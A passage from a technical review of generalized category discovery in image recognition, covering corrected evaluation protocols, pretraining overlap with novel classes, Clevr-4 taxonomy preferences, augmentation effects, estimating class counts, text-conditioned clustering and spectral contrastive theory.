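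The single pairing scores higher than the best pairing that keeps the known classes in their slots exactly when some cycle containing a known class has a negative margin. This is because any reassignment splits into separate cycles whose margins add up, and cycles containing only novel classes cannot raise the score, since the novel slots already have their best pairing.

Other researchers had noticed parts of the problem. *Class-incremental Novel Class Discovery* (2022) reports that an earlier method, ResTune, scored 0% on novel classes when it had to choose among all classes, because it put every novel test image into a known class. Vaze and colleagues noted in the muGCD paper that the pairing had partly hidden their classifier's collapse onto the known classes.

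### Scores with the known slots held fixed

The corrected protocol, semantics-preserving evaluation, counts an image of a known class as correct only if the model puts it in that class's own slot. An image of a novel class in a known class's slot is always counted as wrong. The Hungarian algorithm is used only to pair novel slots with novel classes, based on the novel-class images in those slots. If the numbers of novel slots and novel classes differ, the evaluator adds empty ones to the smaller set.

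Wang and colleagues scored the same predictions both ways for seven combinations of method and pretrained network. The scores were identical on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. On CUB and FGVC-Aircraft, the correction lowered novel accuracy by at most three points, and in one case on CUB accuracy rose slightly. The largest drop on Stanford Cars was 12 points, and the drops on Herbarium19 ranged from 17 to 26 points.

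The table shows each method's percent accuracy on the novel species of Herbarium19, with its rank in brackets. LegoGCD and BIA modify SimGCD, and TAR is an add-on for GET.

| Method | Pretrained network | Single pairing | Known slots fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | CLIP | 41.11 (1) | 17.10 (4) |
| SimGCD | CLIP | 38.26 (2) | 12.63 (7) |
| GET with TAR | CLIP | 37.77 (3) | 16.46 (5) |
| LegoGCD | DINO | 37.48 (4) | 17.98 (2) |
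| SimGCD | DINO | 36.72 (5) | 17.66 (3) |
| ProtoGCD | DINO | 35.92 (6) | 18.52 (1) |
| SimGCD with BIA | DINO | 35.65 (7) | 16.34 (6) |

For SimGCD with CLIP, the single pairing had assigned 119 of the 341 known slots to novel species. After this was corrected, about 4,200 fewer images of novel species and about 1,150 more images of known species counted as correct. Accuracy on known species rose from 64.4% to 77.3%. The net loss was 3,076 correct images, exactly the total predicted from the cycle margins.

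The new ranking is fragile, since the top four methods are within 1.5 points of each other. *GET* still has the highest accuracy over all species, at 38.6%. The safer conclusion is that the old ranking on this dataset was weak evidence of which method was better at discovering species.

Wang and colleagues associate the problem with fine-grained datasets, in which the classes look alike, but their results suggest that this similarity is only part of the explanation. The correction barely changes scores on CUB, which is fine-grained. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes of very different kinds, it lowers SimGCD's accuracy on novel classes by about seven points with either pretrained network. A large number of classes and low accuracy probably matter too, because a swap raises the score only when slots hold many images from other classes.

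Clustering methods have no fixed slots, so the corrected protocol uses the labeled images to decide which group stands for each known class and keeps this choice when scoring the unlabeled ones. Under this protocol, the score of SelEx with BIA on the novel species of Herbarium19 fell only from 30.1% to 28.2%. The single pairing would have ranked it below all seven classifiers, but its corrected score is almost ten points above the best of them. The comparison is slightly uncertain because only 83% of the labeled images were in the group chosen for their species, but it casts doubt on SimGCD's apparent nine-point lead over the 2022 clustering baseline on these species.

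### What the lost points mean

The uncorrected score still measures whether the network groups members of a category together. If 46 mosses end up in fern A's slot, the network has grouped them, even though the classifier gives them the wrong name. Wang and colleagues plotted the representations of ten novel species from Herbarium19 and found that several formed clear clusters in models whose corrected accuracy was only about 17%. The models had grouped these species but did not assign them to novel slots.

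An experiment with two extra training losses supports this explanation. One loss makes the average probability the model gives to known slots match the expected share of known-class images in the pool. The other pushes the prototypes of novel classes toward right angles with one another. For SimGCD with CLIP, the two losses raised corrected accuracy on the novel species of Herbarium19 from 12.6% to 43.6%, while accuracy on known species fell from 77.3% to 57.9%. Accuracy on novel species under the single pairing rose only from 38.3% to 45.0%, because that pairing had hidden most of the original errors.

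The researchers set the expected share of known species in the pool using the fact that half of the known-class images in the benchmark have labels. A botanist would not usually know this fraction. When an algorithm estimated the share instead, the result was 63%, although the true figure was about 35%. Novel accuracy still reached 32.7%.

Neither protocol gives credit for a sensible group that the annotators did not define. In *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024), the CROW method formed separate groups for double-decker buses, old-style cars and cars with animals in VisDA, a dataset with 12 broad classes. CROW also put people with skateboards into the skateboard group. The one-to-one pairing counts many of these images as errors, although a person sorting them might have made the same choices.

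### Were the novel classes new to the network?

A discovery method isn't given the names of a benchmark's novel classes, but the pretrained network it uses can already have trained on images of them. DINO was trained on ImageNet, which includes all of ImageNet-100. Ordinary k-means on DINO's representations scored 71.3% on the novel classes of ImageNet-100, while the full 2022 method of Vaze and colleagues, which also used labels for the known classes, scored 66.3%.

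DINOv2's training data overlaps more with the benchmarks. *DINOv2* (2023) lists ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, as part of that data. The developers also used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Stanford Cars and FGVC-Aircraft to retrieve similar images for pretraining. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes the resulting collection as "closely aligned with downstream classic vision evaluation tasks". CLIP's training data may have included the names of novel classes as well as their pictures.

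The best-known sign of this advantage is that k-means reached 67.6% accuracy on CUB using DINOv2's representations and no labels. The table compares the percent accuracy of k-means on novel classes with that of methods that used labels for the known classes. Vaze and colleagues tested all of them with DINOv2.

| Method | CUB | Stanford Cars | FGVC-Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, no labels | 71.1 | 31.8 | 19.9 |
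| 2022 baseline | 72.3 | 64.7 | 59.2 |
| SimGCD | 68.3 | 66.6 | 60.9 |
| muGCD | 73.1 | 68.9 | 65.1 |

On CUB, labels and discovery training added at most two points, and SimGCD did worse than k-means, so most of the accuracy on "novel" birds came from the pretrained network. But the best method beat k-means by 37 points on cars and 45 on aircraft. DINOv2's developers had used both datasets to select pretraining images, so exposure to similar images does not by itself produce clusters that match the classes.

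### Experiments that reduce or vary the overlap

*Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* reports the most direct test, using Office31, a set of photographs of 31 kinds of office objects. The researchers trained one network on all of ImageNet, with labels, and another without the ImageNet classes that corresponded to the novel classes in Office31. For the novel class "desk chair", for instance, they removed desks, barber chairs, folding chairs and rocking chairs. They then ran discovery on Office31 with each network. Accuracy on the novel classes was 56.4% with the network trained on all of ImageNet and 55.8% with the other.

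Overlap evidently mattered little there, but office objects are easy to tell apart, and a network might separate staplers from printers without having trained on images of either. It is less clear whether a network that had never trained on images of warblers could separate warbler species. No equivalent test of DINOv2 or CLIP seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

*Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) reports that switching to DINOv2 slightly improved results on its other datasets but not on ImageNet-100, and suggests that pretraining had already made good use of those images. This is indirect evidence, based on a remark about one result with no control.

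In *Label-Agnostic Category Discovery*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the labels and kept the DINO network the same. Their method uses labels from one dataset to group the images in another, unlabeled dataset. On CUB it scored 33.3% with labels from Open Images and 52.0% with labels from ImageNet, compared with 35.8% for k-means. ImageNet labels scored 10.6 points higher than Open Images labels on a dataset of cat and dog breeds and 2.2 points higher on flowers, but slightly lower on food. ImageNet has dozens of bird species and more than a hundred dog breeds but few flowers, so the gains roughly follow how much its categories overlap with those in the unlabeled dataset. The gains may also reflect the labels' level of detail, since training on breed labels can make a network more sensitive to small differences even when the unlabeled dataset doesn't contain those breeds.

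Training from scratch removes outside data. *Composing Novel Classes* (2024) reports that SimGCD with a small network trained this way, ResNet18, scored 30.2% on the novel classes of CIFAR-100, 11.2% on ImageNet-100 and 10.7% on CUB. With a network pretrained using DINO, it scored 77.8%, 77.9% and 57.7%. The small network still reached 75.1% on the known classes of ImageNet-100, so it discovered little despite learning well from the labels. The paper's own method, which reuses concepts learned from known classes, raised novel accuracy on ImageNet-100 to 36.0%. Because the two networks also differ in size and design, the drops from DINO to ResNet18 do not isolate the effect of overlap between the outside data and the novel classes.

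Models trained from scratch can discover categories very well when the classes are distinct. Vaze and colleagues used the muGCD method to train a ResNet18 only on Clevr-4, with labels for five of the ten colors. It reached 99.2% accuracy on the other five. When the classes were textures instead of colors, it reached 55.5%.

### Conclusions that survive both corrections

Models can form groups for classes that were in neither their labels nor their pretraining. They did so for the colors in Clevr-4, and UNO did so for the novel classes of CIFAR-10, where it scored 93.3% while choosing among all ten classes and using no outside images. Mismapping is an unlikely explanation for either result, because the models would have had to misclassify most images of the labeled classes.

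The bias toward known classes also remains after the correction, and it is stronger than the usual scores suggest. For SimGCD with DINO on Herbarium19, the correction widens the gap between accuracy on known and novel classes from 21 to 49 points.

Labels and discovery training can add a lot to what a pretrained network provides. On FGVC-Aircraft, SimGCD scores 41 points higher than k-means with the same network, a gap far larger than any correction Wang and colleagues found on that dataset. The method might still do worse on aircraft unlike any in the pretraining data, since the labels may mainly help it use distinctions the network had already learned.

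High scores on CUB and ImageNet-100 are therefore weak evidence that a model could discover a species or object truly new to it. Herbarium19 is probably a better test, because pressed plants look unlike most pretraining images. The seven classifiers' corrected scores on its novel species ranged from 12.6% to 18.5%, hardly better than the 12.8% that k-means achieved with DINO and no labels. SimGCD with DINO reached 39.8% when the two extra losses were added, so discovery training can help on this dataset too, if the model learns to keep novel species out of the slots for known species.

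## Which grouping a model picks, and how fine, when several fit the data

Benchmarks for category discovery compare a model's groups with one official set of classes. But a botanist could sort unlabeled herbarium sheets by species, country, decade of collection or paper color, and each of these groupings, or taxonomies, would be correct. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a supermarket with labels for spaghetti and penne. The shop presumably wants a model to identify macaroni and fusilli as new classes, but the model could divide the products just as neatly by the color of their packaging. The unlabeled images alone do not show which taxonomy the user wants.

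### What the impossibility theorems prove

In the 1960s, Satosi Watanabe proved what is now called the ugly duckling theorem. He treated a property as the set of objects that have it, so two swans and a duckling have eight possible properties, one for each subset of the three birds. Any two birds appear together in two subsets, the pair itself and the set of all three. So if all properties count equally, the duckling is as similar to each swan as the swans are to each other. The same holds for n objects, where every pair shares 2^(n−2) properties.

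Similarity requires some properties to count more than others. Trained networks weight properties very unevenly, so the theorem does not describe them, and it also does not show that all groupings are equally useful. The uneven weighting is part of a network's inductive bias, which is whatever makes a model settle on one solution over others that fit the data equally well.

Jon Kleinberg's *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002) starts one step later, with the distances between objects already given. It considers three conditions on a method that turns distances into groups:

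- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the groups unchanged.
- Richness: every possible division into groups results from some set of distances.
- Consistency: moving objects closer together within groups and farther apart between groups leaves the groups unchanged.

Kleinberg proved that no method satisfies all three. With only two plants, for example, there is a single distance, and under scale invariance the method must give the same result whatever that distance is. It therefore cannot put the plants together at some distances and apart at others, as richness requires.

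For larger sets, a method that satisfies both scale invariance and consistency can never return one division for some distances and a finer version of it for others. If it can divide a set of plants into genera, it can never divide that set into the species within those genera. The theorem is mainly about how fine the groups should be. Any two of the conditions are compatible, so the theorem does not prove that clustering is impossible. A user who fixes the number of groups, for example, gives up richness. In 2008, Ben-David and Ackerman restated the conditions as requirements on a measure of clustering quality and found that all of them could hold at once.

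Locatello and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, come closest to the choice between shape and color. Disentanglement means learning a representation in which each number tracks one underlying factor of the data. They proved that if independent factors generate the data, infinitely many other sets of factors, each mixing all the original ones, generate exactly the same distribution. For example, let a and b be independent factors with standard normal distributions, and define

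u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

Then u and v are also independent and standard normal. No amount of unlabeled data can show whether a and b or u and v are the "real" factors.

The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not reliably pick out the good models without labels. The theorem holds only if nothing restricts the model or the data, so it does not rule out success with inductive biases that happen to suit a dataset. It also does not address how a model groups the images. An algorithm might recover shape and color perfectly as two factors and still have no basis for sorting the images by one of them.

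### Clevr-4

Vaze and colleagues built Clevr-4 to study that problem. It consists of computer-generated scenes, each with one to ten objects on a plain background. All objects in a scene have the same shape, color and texture, while their sizes, positions and orientations vary. Each scene belongs to one of ten classes in each of four taxonomies:

- Shape, such as cube, teapot or gear
- Color, such as red, cyan or gray
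- Texture, such as rubber, brick or zigzag
- Count, from one object to ten

The researchers drew the four values independently, so a scene's shape gives almost no information about its color. They also gave every taxonomy ten classes so that the number of classes couldn't reveal which taxonomy they had in mind.

They first ran k-means, with ten groups and no labels, on the representations of existing pretrained networks. The table gives clustering accuracies in percent, where the lowest possible score with ten equal classes is 10. iBOT adds the prediction of hidden image patches to DINO's training, and MAE is a masked autoencoder, which reconstructs the missing pixels of an image.

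| Pretrained network | Texture | Shape | Color | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 11.6 | 98.1 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| DINO | 16.0 | 86.2 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| iBOT | 14.4 | 85.9 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| CLIP | 12.4 | 78.7 | 12.3 | 17.9 |
| ResNet50 trained on ImageNet labels | 13.2 | 76.8 | 15.2 | 12.9 |
| MAE | 15.1 | 13.5 | 64.7 | 13.9 |

With nearly every network, k-means grouped the scenes by shape, but with MAE it grouped them by color. Low scores on the other taxonomies are expected even when the clustering works well, because a division that matches shape perfectly should score about 10% on each of the three independent taxonomies, for an average of 32.5% across all four. DINOv2 averages 33.5%. It would look almost flawless on a benchmark with only the shape labels and useless on one with only the color labels.

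The preference for shape also contradicts a 2019 finding by Geirhos and colleagues that networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture more than shape. The Clevr-4 textures are mostly black-and-white patterns wrapped around objects, so the two results may concern different things.

### Labels for half the classes

In the discovery version of Clevr-4, the model receives labels for five of the ten classes in one taxonomy. In the count taxonomy, the labeled classes are scenes with one to five objects. About 2,100 to 2,300 of the 8,400 images have labels, depending on the taxonomy. Vaze and colleagues trained SimGCD from three starting points and measured percent accuracy over all ten classes.

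| Starting point | Texture | Shape | Color | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (ResNet18), from scratch | 58.1 | 97.8 | 96.7 | 67.6 |
| MAE | 54.1 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 53.0 |
| DINOv2 | 76.5 | 99.9 | 87.4 | 51.3 |

Training with labels can change which grouping a model picks. A model trained this way from DINOv2 reached 87.4% accuracy on color, whereas k-means on the original DINOv2 representation had scored 11.6%. Yet the small network did better on color and beat DINOv2 on count by 16 points, though it had trained on 8,400 images and DINOv2 on 142 million. When the researchers left the pretrained networks unchanged and only held the labeled images fixed during k-means, accuracy rose on some taxonomies, but the original preferences remained.

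They conclude that a discovery model inherits the biases of its pretraining. The texture results complicate this conclusion. DINOv2 was by far the best starting point for texture, even though k-means had found almost no trace of texture in DINOv2. The grouping k-means finds is therefore a poor guide to what further training can bring out. The small network also has a different design from the other two, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

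Most of the remaining errors were on novel classes. For count, SimGCD with the small network scored 95.7% on the known classes and 53.9% on the novel ones. The same network trained with labels for all ten counts reached 96.8% on test images, so it was large enough for the task. The representation learned with SimGCD also placed the scenes in order of count, including those with six to ten objects, for which it had no labels. But there may not be gaps between consecutive counts, and without gaps a clustering algorithm may have trouble separating scenes of seven objects from scenes of eight.

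### What sets the preference

The alterations a designer applies to training images determine much of what a network ignores. Many methods train the network to give two altered copies of an image similar representations. Suppose half the squared length of each representation encodes shape and the other half encodes color. If color jitter, a random change of hue and brightness, makes the color parts of the two copies unrelated, the cosine similarity of the full representations is 0.5. A network that encodes shape alone can raise it to 1. Training thus favors dropping color, even though nobody decided that color was unimportant for the user's purpose.

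Vaze and colleagues tested the 2022 baseline on Clevr-4 with different image augmentations. Its accuracy in grouping images by color was 84.5% with light cropping and flipping, but fell to 26.1% with color jitter. Its accuracy in grouping them by count fell from 65.2% to 46.6% when light rotation was replaced with cutout, which blanks out part of the image and may hide an object.

Strong alterations can help when the wanted classes survive them. On CUB's novel bird species, muGCD scored 30.6% with light cropping. Aggressive cropping raised this to 44.7%, and adding blur and solarization, which inverts the brightest pixels, raised it to 64.6%. Aggressive cropping is among the alterations that the researchers found harmful for count, because a crop can cut objects out of the scene. By choosing the alterations, the designer partly chooses the taxonomy. (A spectral theory of augmentations, covered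 in the next section, gives this effect a precise form.)

Even a feature that survives every alteration may go unlearned if an easier one does the job. The contrastive loss only requires the network to pick out an image's other copy from the rest of the batch. Consider a batch of ten scenes, each in a different color, with no color jitter. If the network encodes only color, matching copies have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. With a temperature of 0.1, the loss is

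−log [e^10 / (e^10 + 9)] ≈ 0.0004

When color alone is enough to tell the images in a batch apart, a contrastive network that has learned color gains almost nothing by also learning shape. In a batch of 100 scenes with ten in each color, the same network can't tell a red cube from the nine other red scenes. Its loss is about 2.3, and learning shape would help reduce it. What a contrastive network learns can therefore depend on how hard it is to distinguish the images in a batch.

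This effect is known as feature suppression. Ting Chen, Luo and Li (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, demonstrated it by pasting handwritten digits onto ImageNet photographs, with the same digit on both copies of each photograph. As they used more distinct digit images, the network's representation became better for recognizing digits and worse for recognizing the objects in the photographs. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can Contrastive Learning Avoid Shortcut Solutions?*, made the task harder by choosing more similar images for the network to tell apart. This improved some features but suppressed others that the network had represented well. Suppression can also leave deployed models dependent on shortcuts, which a later section discusses.

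The training objective matters too. DINO and MAE both used ImageNet and a vision transformer of the same size, yet k-means sorted the scenes by shape with DINO and by color with MAE. MAE has to predict the color of missing pixels, while DINO's training rewards agreement between copies of an image whose colors differ. Because the two models differ in both their objectives and how their training images were altered, comparing them cannot separate the two effects. The more likely causes of MAE's preference for color are pixel reconstruction and the lack of color changes during training. Hiding parts of the image is probably not the cause, because iBOT also predicts hidden patches and still favors shape.

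### Weaker groupings in the same representation

K-means groups data by the directions along which representations vary most, so a dominant property can hide others. Vaze and colleagues removed the strongest directions and clustered what was left. When they removed the top three from MAE's representation, the accuracy of clustering by shape rose almost sevenfold.

In *Federated Dataset Simulation*, Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with another measure, normalized mutual information (NMI), which is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. For DINOv2, removing ten directions lowered the NMI with shape from 0.928 to 0.186 and raised the NMI with texture from 0.035 to 0.428. The NMI with color stayed below 0.012.

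The two papers disagree about MAE. In the newer one, MAE's original representation showed little grouping by color, with an NMI of 0.073, and the NMI rose to 0.496 only after the researchers removed five directions. A vision transformer produces many vectors for each image, and the two groups may have combined them differently. If so, how researchers combine the vectors can also change the preferred taxonomy.

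Labels give more direct evidence that a representation can contain a grouping k-means does not find. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Purification for Conditional Representation Learning*, trained a simple classifier on CLIP's representation with ten labeled scenes per color. Its accuracy on other scenes was 70.0%, compared with 12.2% for k-means on the same representation. CLIP's network had not changed, so its representation must already have contained the information about color.

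On real photographs, the subject of the picture tends to dominate. Siomos and colleagues clustered four datasets with DINOv2 and compared the groups with labels for various properties, which a vision-language model and a language model had generated. With ten groups, the average agreement was 0.377 for the main object, the scene and the cuisine, but only 0.060 for lighting, color, camera angle and size. (These figures use adjusted mutual information, or AMI, a version of NMI corrected for chance.)

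The number of groups also affected which property the grouping followed. On ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, agreement with the type of scene fell from 0.492 with five groups to 0.382 with twenty. On photographs of food, agreement with the cuisine rose from 0.117 to 0.255. Someone who chooses the number of groups may therefore unknowingly choose which property the images are grouped by.

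### Estimating the number of classes

The Oxford-Pets photographs can be sorted by kind of animal into either two classes, cats and dogs, or 37 breeds. Bian and colleagues plotted DINO's representations of these photographs and report that the network distinguished only cats from dogs, whereas their trained method separated the breeds. That probably understates what DINO had learned, because they also report that k-means on its representations reached 73.0% accuracy on the 37 breeds when the number of groups was set to 37, compared with 86.8% for their full method.

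Most ways of estimating the number of classes, K, use known classes to decide how fine the groups should be. In their 2019 paper on DTC, Han and colleagues set aside some known classes, hide the labels of some of these classes, and cluster the set-aside images together with the unlabeled pool for different values of K. They base their estimate on the average of two values, the K that best recovers the hidden classes and the K that gives the most compact and separate groups in the pool. The 2022 baseline runs k-means on all the images and searches for the K that gives the highest accuracy on the labeled ones.

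This works because the one-to-one pairing in clustering accuracy penalizes groups that are too coarse or too fine. For example, three known ferns might have 30 labeled sheets each. If K is too small and two ferns share a group, only 60 of the 90 sheets count as correct. If K is too large and one fern splits into groups of 20 and 10, 80 count as correct. With the right K, all 90 can be correct. The method then assumes that the novel classes are as fine as the known ones. If the labels divide ferns into species but mosses only into families, no single K is right for both.

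Other methods look for structure in the data. GPC represents each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points, then splits and merges the clouds during training. CMS merges groups step by step, and DCCL links similar images into a network and searches it for communities. The survey by He and colleagues compares the resulting estimates. The estimate in the last row relies on taking a small sample of image pairs from the labeled data and checking whether the two images in each pair belong to the same class.

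| Method | Pretrained network | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | CUB | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | – | 100 | 100 | 200 | 196 |
| 2022 baseline | DINO | 100 | 109 | 231 | 230 |
| DCCL | DINO | 146 | 129 | 172 | 192 |
| PIM | DINO | 95 | 102 | 227 | 169 |
| CiPR | DINO | 103 | 100 | 182 | 182 |
| GPC | DINO | 100 | 103 | 212 | 201 |
| CMS | DINO | 97 | 116 | 170 | 156 |
| 2022 baseline | DINOv2 | 100 | 100 | 211 | 215 |
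| Pair checks | DINOv2 | 100 | 101 | 202 | 194 |

On the two datasets with fine distinctions, CUB and Stanford Cars, estimates of the number of classes with DINO are off by up to about 20%, some too high and some too low. DINOv2 makes the baseline more accurate, though its developers had used Stanford Cars to select pretraining images. Pair checks are the most accurate method on CUB and Stanford Cars, which makes sense because each answer gives information about the intended fineness. However, they estimated 123 classes for FGVC-Aircraft, which has 100.

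Bian and colleagues let the user choose how fine the categories should be. The user picks a level in the category tree of a large labeled collection such as ImageNet, from "animal or vehicle" down to individual species. The method retrieves labeled categories at that level that resemble the unlabeled images, then clusters both together to estimate K, the number of categories in the unlabeled data. It estimated 197 classes for the 200 in CUB and 38 for the 37 in Oxford-Pets, but 208 for the 257 in Caltech256, a collection of everyday objects, a 19% error. They found that the estimate depends mainly on how many labeled categories they retrieve. They used 150 for CUB and 20 for Oxford-Pets, so the user needs some idea of the answer beforehand.

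A moderately wrong K often does little harm to accuracy. When Vaze and colleagues gave muGCD 231 classes for CUB, its accuracy fell from 65.7% to 62.0%, and with 230 classes for Stanford Cars it fell from 56.5% to 56.3%. SimGCD lost almost five points on Stanford Cars but gained one on CUB. However, these tests used only 15 to 17% too many classes, so they provide little evidence about larger errors, which are possible when, for example, a botanist does not know whether a stack of specimens holds 50 species or 500.

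### Equal sizes and rare classes

A method given the correct number of classes, K, can still find the wrong classes if it favors groups of equal size. SimGCD and muGCD, for example, reward evenly spread predictions, which can favor splitting a common species over recognizing two rare ones.

Suppose a pool has 80 sheets of fern A and 10 of each of two mosses, and the classifier has three slots. The table compares the correct grouping with two wrong ones on entropy, which the methods reward, and on clustering accuracy.

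| Grouping | Sizes | Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80, 10, 10 | 0.64 | 100% |
| Fern A split, mosses merged | 40, 40, 20 | 1.05 | 50% |
| Fern A whole, mosses merged | 80, 20, 0 | 0.50 | 90% |

The reward is highest for the grouping that splits fern A. A model could make that split by separating young fronds from old ones and be just as confident about every sheet. Its other losses may prevent this, but Vaze and colleagues weighted the spreading reward twice as heavily on most real datasets as on cars and aircraft. The last row shows a weakness of the score. A model that fails to separate two of the three species still scores 90%, because the rare species have so few sheets.

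Estimates of K can miss rare classes for the same reason. Accuracy computed over images depends mostly on the common classes, and the DTC procedure ends by discarding groups much smaller than the largest. Discarding them is sensible if they are noise, but a stack may well contain only two or three sheets of an undescribed species.

### Choosing the taxonomy in words

Since 2023, several methods have let the user name the taxonomy. In *Image Clustering Conditioned on Text Criteria*, Kwon and colleagues (2023) combined a vision-language model, which describes images, with a language model that sorts the descriptions. Siomos and colleagues adapted this procedure, which works as follows for the criterion "color":

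1. The vision-language model describes each image, focusing exclusively on color.
2. The language model reduces each description to one word.
3. The language model merges these words into a requested number of categories.
4. It assigns each description to one of the categories.

They tested it on 10,531 Clevr-4 scenes with two openly available models, InternVL3.5-38B for the descriptions and Llama 3.3-70B for the sorting. Neither model used the dataset's labels.

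Wang and colleagues instead use words to select part of CLIP's representation. Their method, SP-CRL, uses a language model to list terms for the criterion, such as names of colors, and CLIP's text encoder to turn them into vectors. Because CLIP places images and texts in the same space, the main directions of these vectors indicate where it encodes color. The method then keeps only the part of each image's representation that lies along those directions.

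One difficulty is that the directions for different criteria overlap. If a color direction and a shape direction have a cosine similarity of 0.3, then 30% of the image's component along the shape direction also shows up along the color direction. SP-CRL therefore discards the less specific color directions and first removes the part of the image that belongs to a competing criterion:

Ĩ = I − I Nᵀ N, and then R = Ĩ Tᵀ T

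I is the image's representation, the rows of N are the directions to remove, the rows of T are the directions to keep, and R is the result. K-means scored 89.9% on color using R, compared with 12.2% using the full CLIP representation. Keeping the color directions without either refinement scored 70.8%. None of this required training.

Both papers report NMI on the same number of Clevr-4 scenes, so their results are roughly comparable. Each figure is the NMI between the groups and the taxonomy the researchers requested, except in the first column, which has no requested taxonomy and uses the same k-means groups throughout.

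| Taxonomy | CLIP, no criterion | SP-CRL | InternVL3.5 and Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Color | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Texture | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Count | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

With InternVL3.5 and Llama 3.3, each criterion produced groups that matched its own taxonomy far better than any other. The average NMI with the other three taxonomies was 0.012. The texture result is somewhat inflated, because the researchers revised that prompt after scoring some of the output against the true textures. When they used two smaller models from the Qwen3 family with the original prompt, the NMI for texture was 0.27. Shape fell to 0.67 and color to 0.71, but every criterion still matched its own taxonomy best.

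The larger models scored lowest on count, which Siomos and colleagues attribute to vision-language models being poor at counting. InternVL3.5 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. SP-CRL's low scores on count and texture are harder to interpret, because CLIP may encode little about these properties or the list of terms may not identify the right directions. *CoTeMIC* (2026), another method that uses text to group images, was tested on seven datasets, including Clevr-4.

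Real photographs rarely have taxonomies as independent as those of Clevr-4. Siomos and colleagues also grouped 68,250 food photographs by cuisine. The groups matched the human labels, which the researchers had merged into five categories, for 73.0% of the images. The human taxonomies in that dataset overlap, with an average AMI of 0.360, because knowing the dish makes the cuisine much easier to guess. A model could therefore score well on cuisine while partly sorting by something else.

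In these experiments the same images, and in SP-CRL even the same representation, yielded different groupings depending on the criterion. For shape and color at least, the models had lacked only a statement of which grouping the user wanted. A criterion stated in words does not settle how fine the grouping should be, so Siomos and colleagues had to request a number of categories for each one, such as seven kinds of main object for one dataset and eight for another. Words also work best for distinctions that people have already named, such as the colors and shapes in Clevr-4. A botanist who can see that two mosses differ but has no term for the difference would have to specify it with labeled sheets.

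## When labels on known classes help discovery and when they mislead

Labels on known classes show a model which differences matter. If a botanist gives the same species name to a fern that dried green and one that dried brown, a model trained on those specimens learns to ignore the color of dried plants. This helps the model group specimens of an unlabeled moss that also vary in color, but it does harm if the unlabeled data contains two mosses that differ mainly in color. Theoretical work since 2021 describes both outcomes, and a 2023 experiment measured them by training on the same images with and without their labels.

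### The augmentation graph

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, describe what contrastive training finds in unlabeled images. They imagine a graph whose nodes are all the altered views that any image could produce. An edge joins two views if one original image could produce both, and its weight is

w(x, x′) = E[P(x | x̄) · P(x′ | x̄)]

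x̄ is an original image, P(x | x̄) is the probability that random alteration turns it into the view x, and the average runs over all originals. A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog have a weight of practically zero. Two very different French bulldogs may share no view either, but a chain of intermediate bulldogs can connect them. A class therefore tends to be a densely connected region with few edges to other regions.

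An eigenvector of this graph gives every node a number, chosen so that a simple operation rescales all the numbers by the same factor. The operation replaces each node's number with the weighted sum of the numbers of the nodes it is linked to, and the factor is the eigenvalue. Eigenvalues are large when strongly linked nodes have similar numbers, so the top eigenvectors vary little within dense regions. HaoChen and colleagues proved that a network producing k numbers per image recovers the top k eigenvectors, up to a linear transformation, if it minimizes

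L(f) = −2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²]

Here x and x⁺ are views of the same image, and x⁻ is a view of another random image. The first term pulls the representations of matching views together, and the second pushes those of unrelated views toward right angles.

The theory also limits the error of a simple classifier trained on this representation to roughly α/ρ², where α is how often an alteration makes an image's class unrecognizable and ρ measures how hard it is to cut the graph's clusters into smaller pieces. This requires k to be more than twice the number of clusters. The limit holds for any classes made of whole clusters, so if each dog breed is a cluster, it covers both the breeds and the broad classes "dog" and "cat". The theorem therefore does not determine how fine the groups should be.

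### Labels as extra edges

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *When and How Does Known Class Help Discover Unknown Ones?*, add labels to this graph. Any two labeled images of the same class count as a matching pair, even if no alteration could turn one into the other. The total weight of an edge is then

w = a · w_label + b · w_image

where a and b set the importance of the two kinds of pairs.

In a four-sheet example, a known fern and a novel moss each have one green sheet and one brown sheet. Each sheet has a weight of 1 with itself, 0.4 with the other sheet of the same plant, and 0.5 with the same-colored sheet of the other plant. The remaining weights are zero.

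The division by color assigns +1 to the green sheets and −1 to the brown ones. The weighted sum for the green fern is 1 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, and the numbers for the other sheets are also multiplied by 1.1, so this division is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.1. The division by plant has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. A third eigenvector gives every sheet the same number and has an eigenvalue of 1.9. A representation with two numbers per image keeps the eigenvectors with the two largest eigenvalues, 1.9 and 1.1, so it separates green from brown but not fern from moss.

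Labeling the two fern sheets as one species adds a weight δ to the edge between them and doesn't change any edge that touches a moss. These are the eigenvalues for δ = 0.3.

| Eigenvector | Without labels | With the fern label |
|---|---|---|
| All sheets on the same side | 1.90 | 2.07 |
| Green against brown | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Fern against moss | 0.90 | 1.03 |

Fern against moss now ranks second. Both ferns get the number 0.42 and both mosses get −0.57, so the green and brown mosses coincide although neither has a label. Each moss is tied to the fern of its own color, and the label has tied the two ferns together. If c is the weight between sheets of the same color and s the weight between sheets of the same plant, with c larger than s, the order changes when

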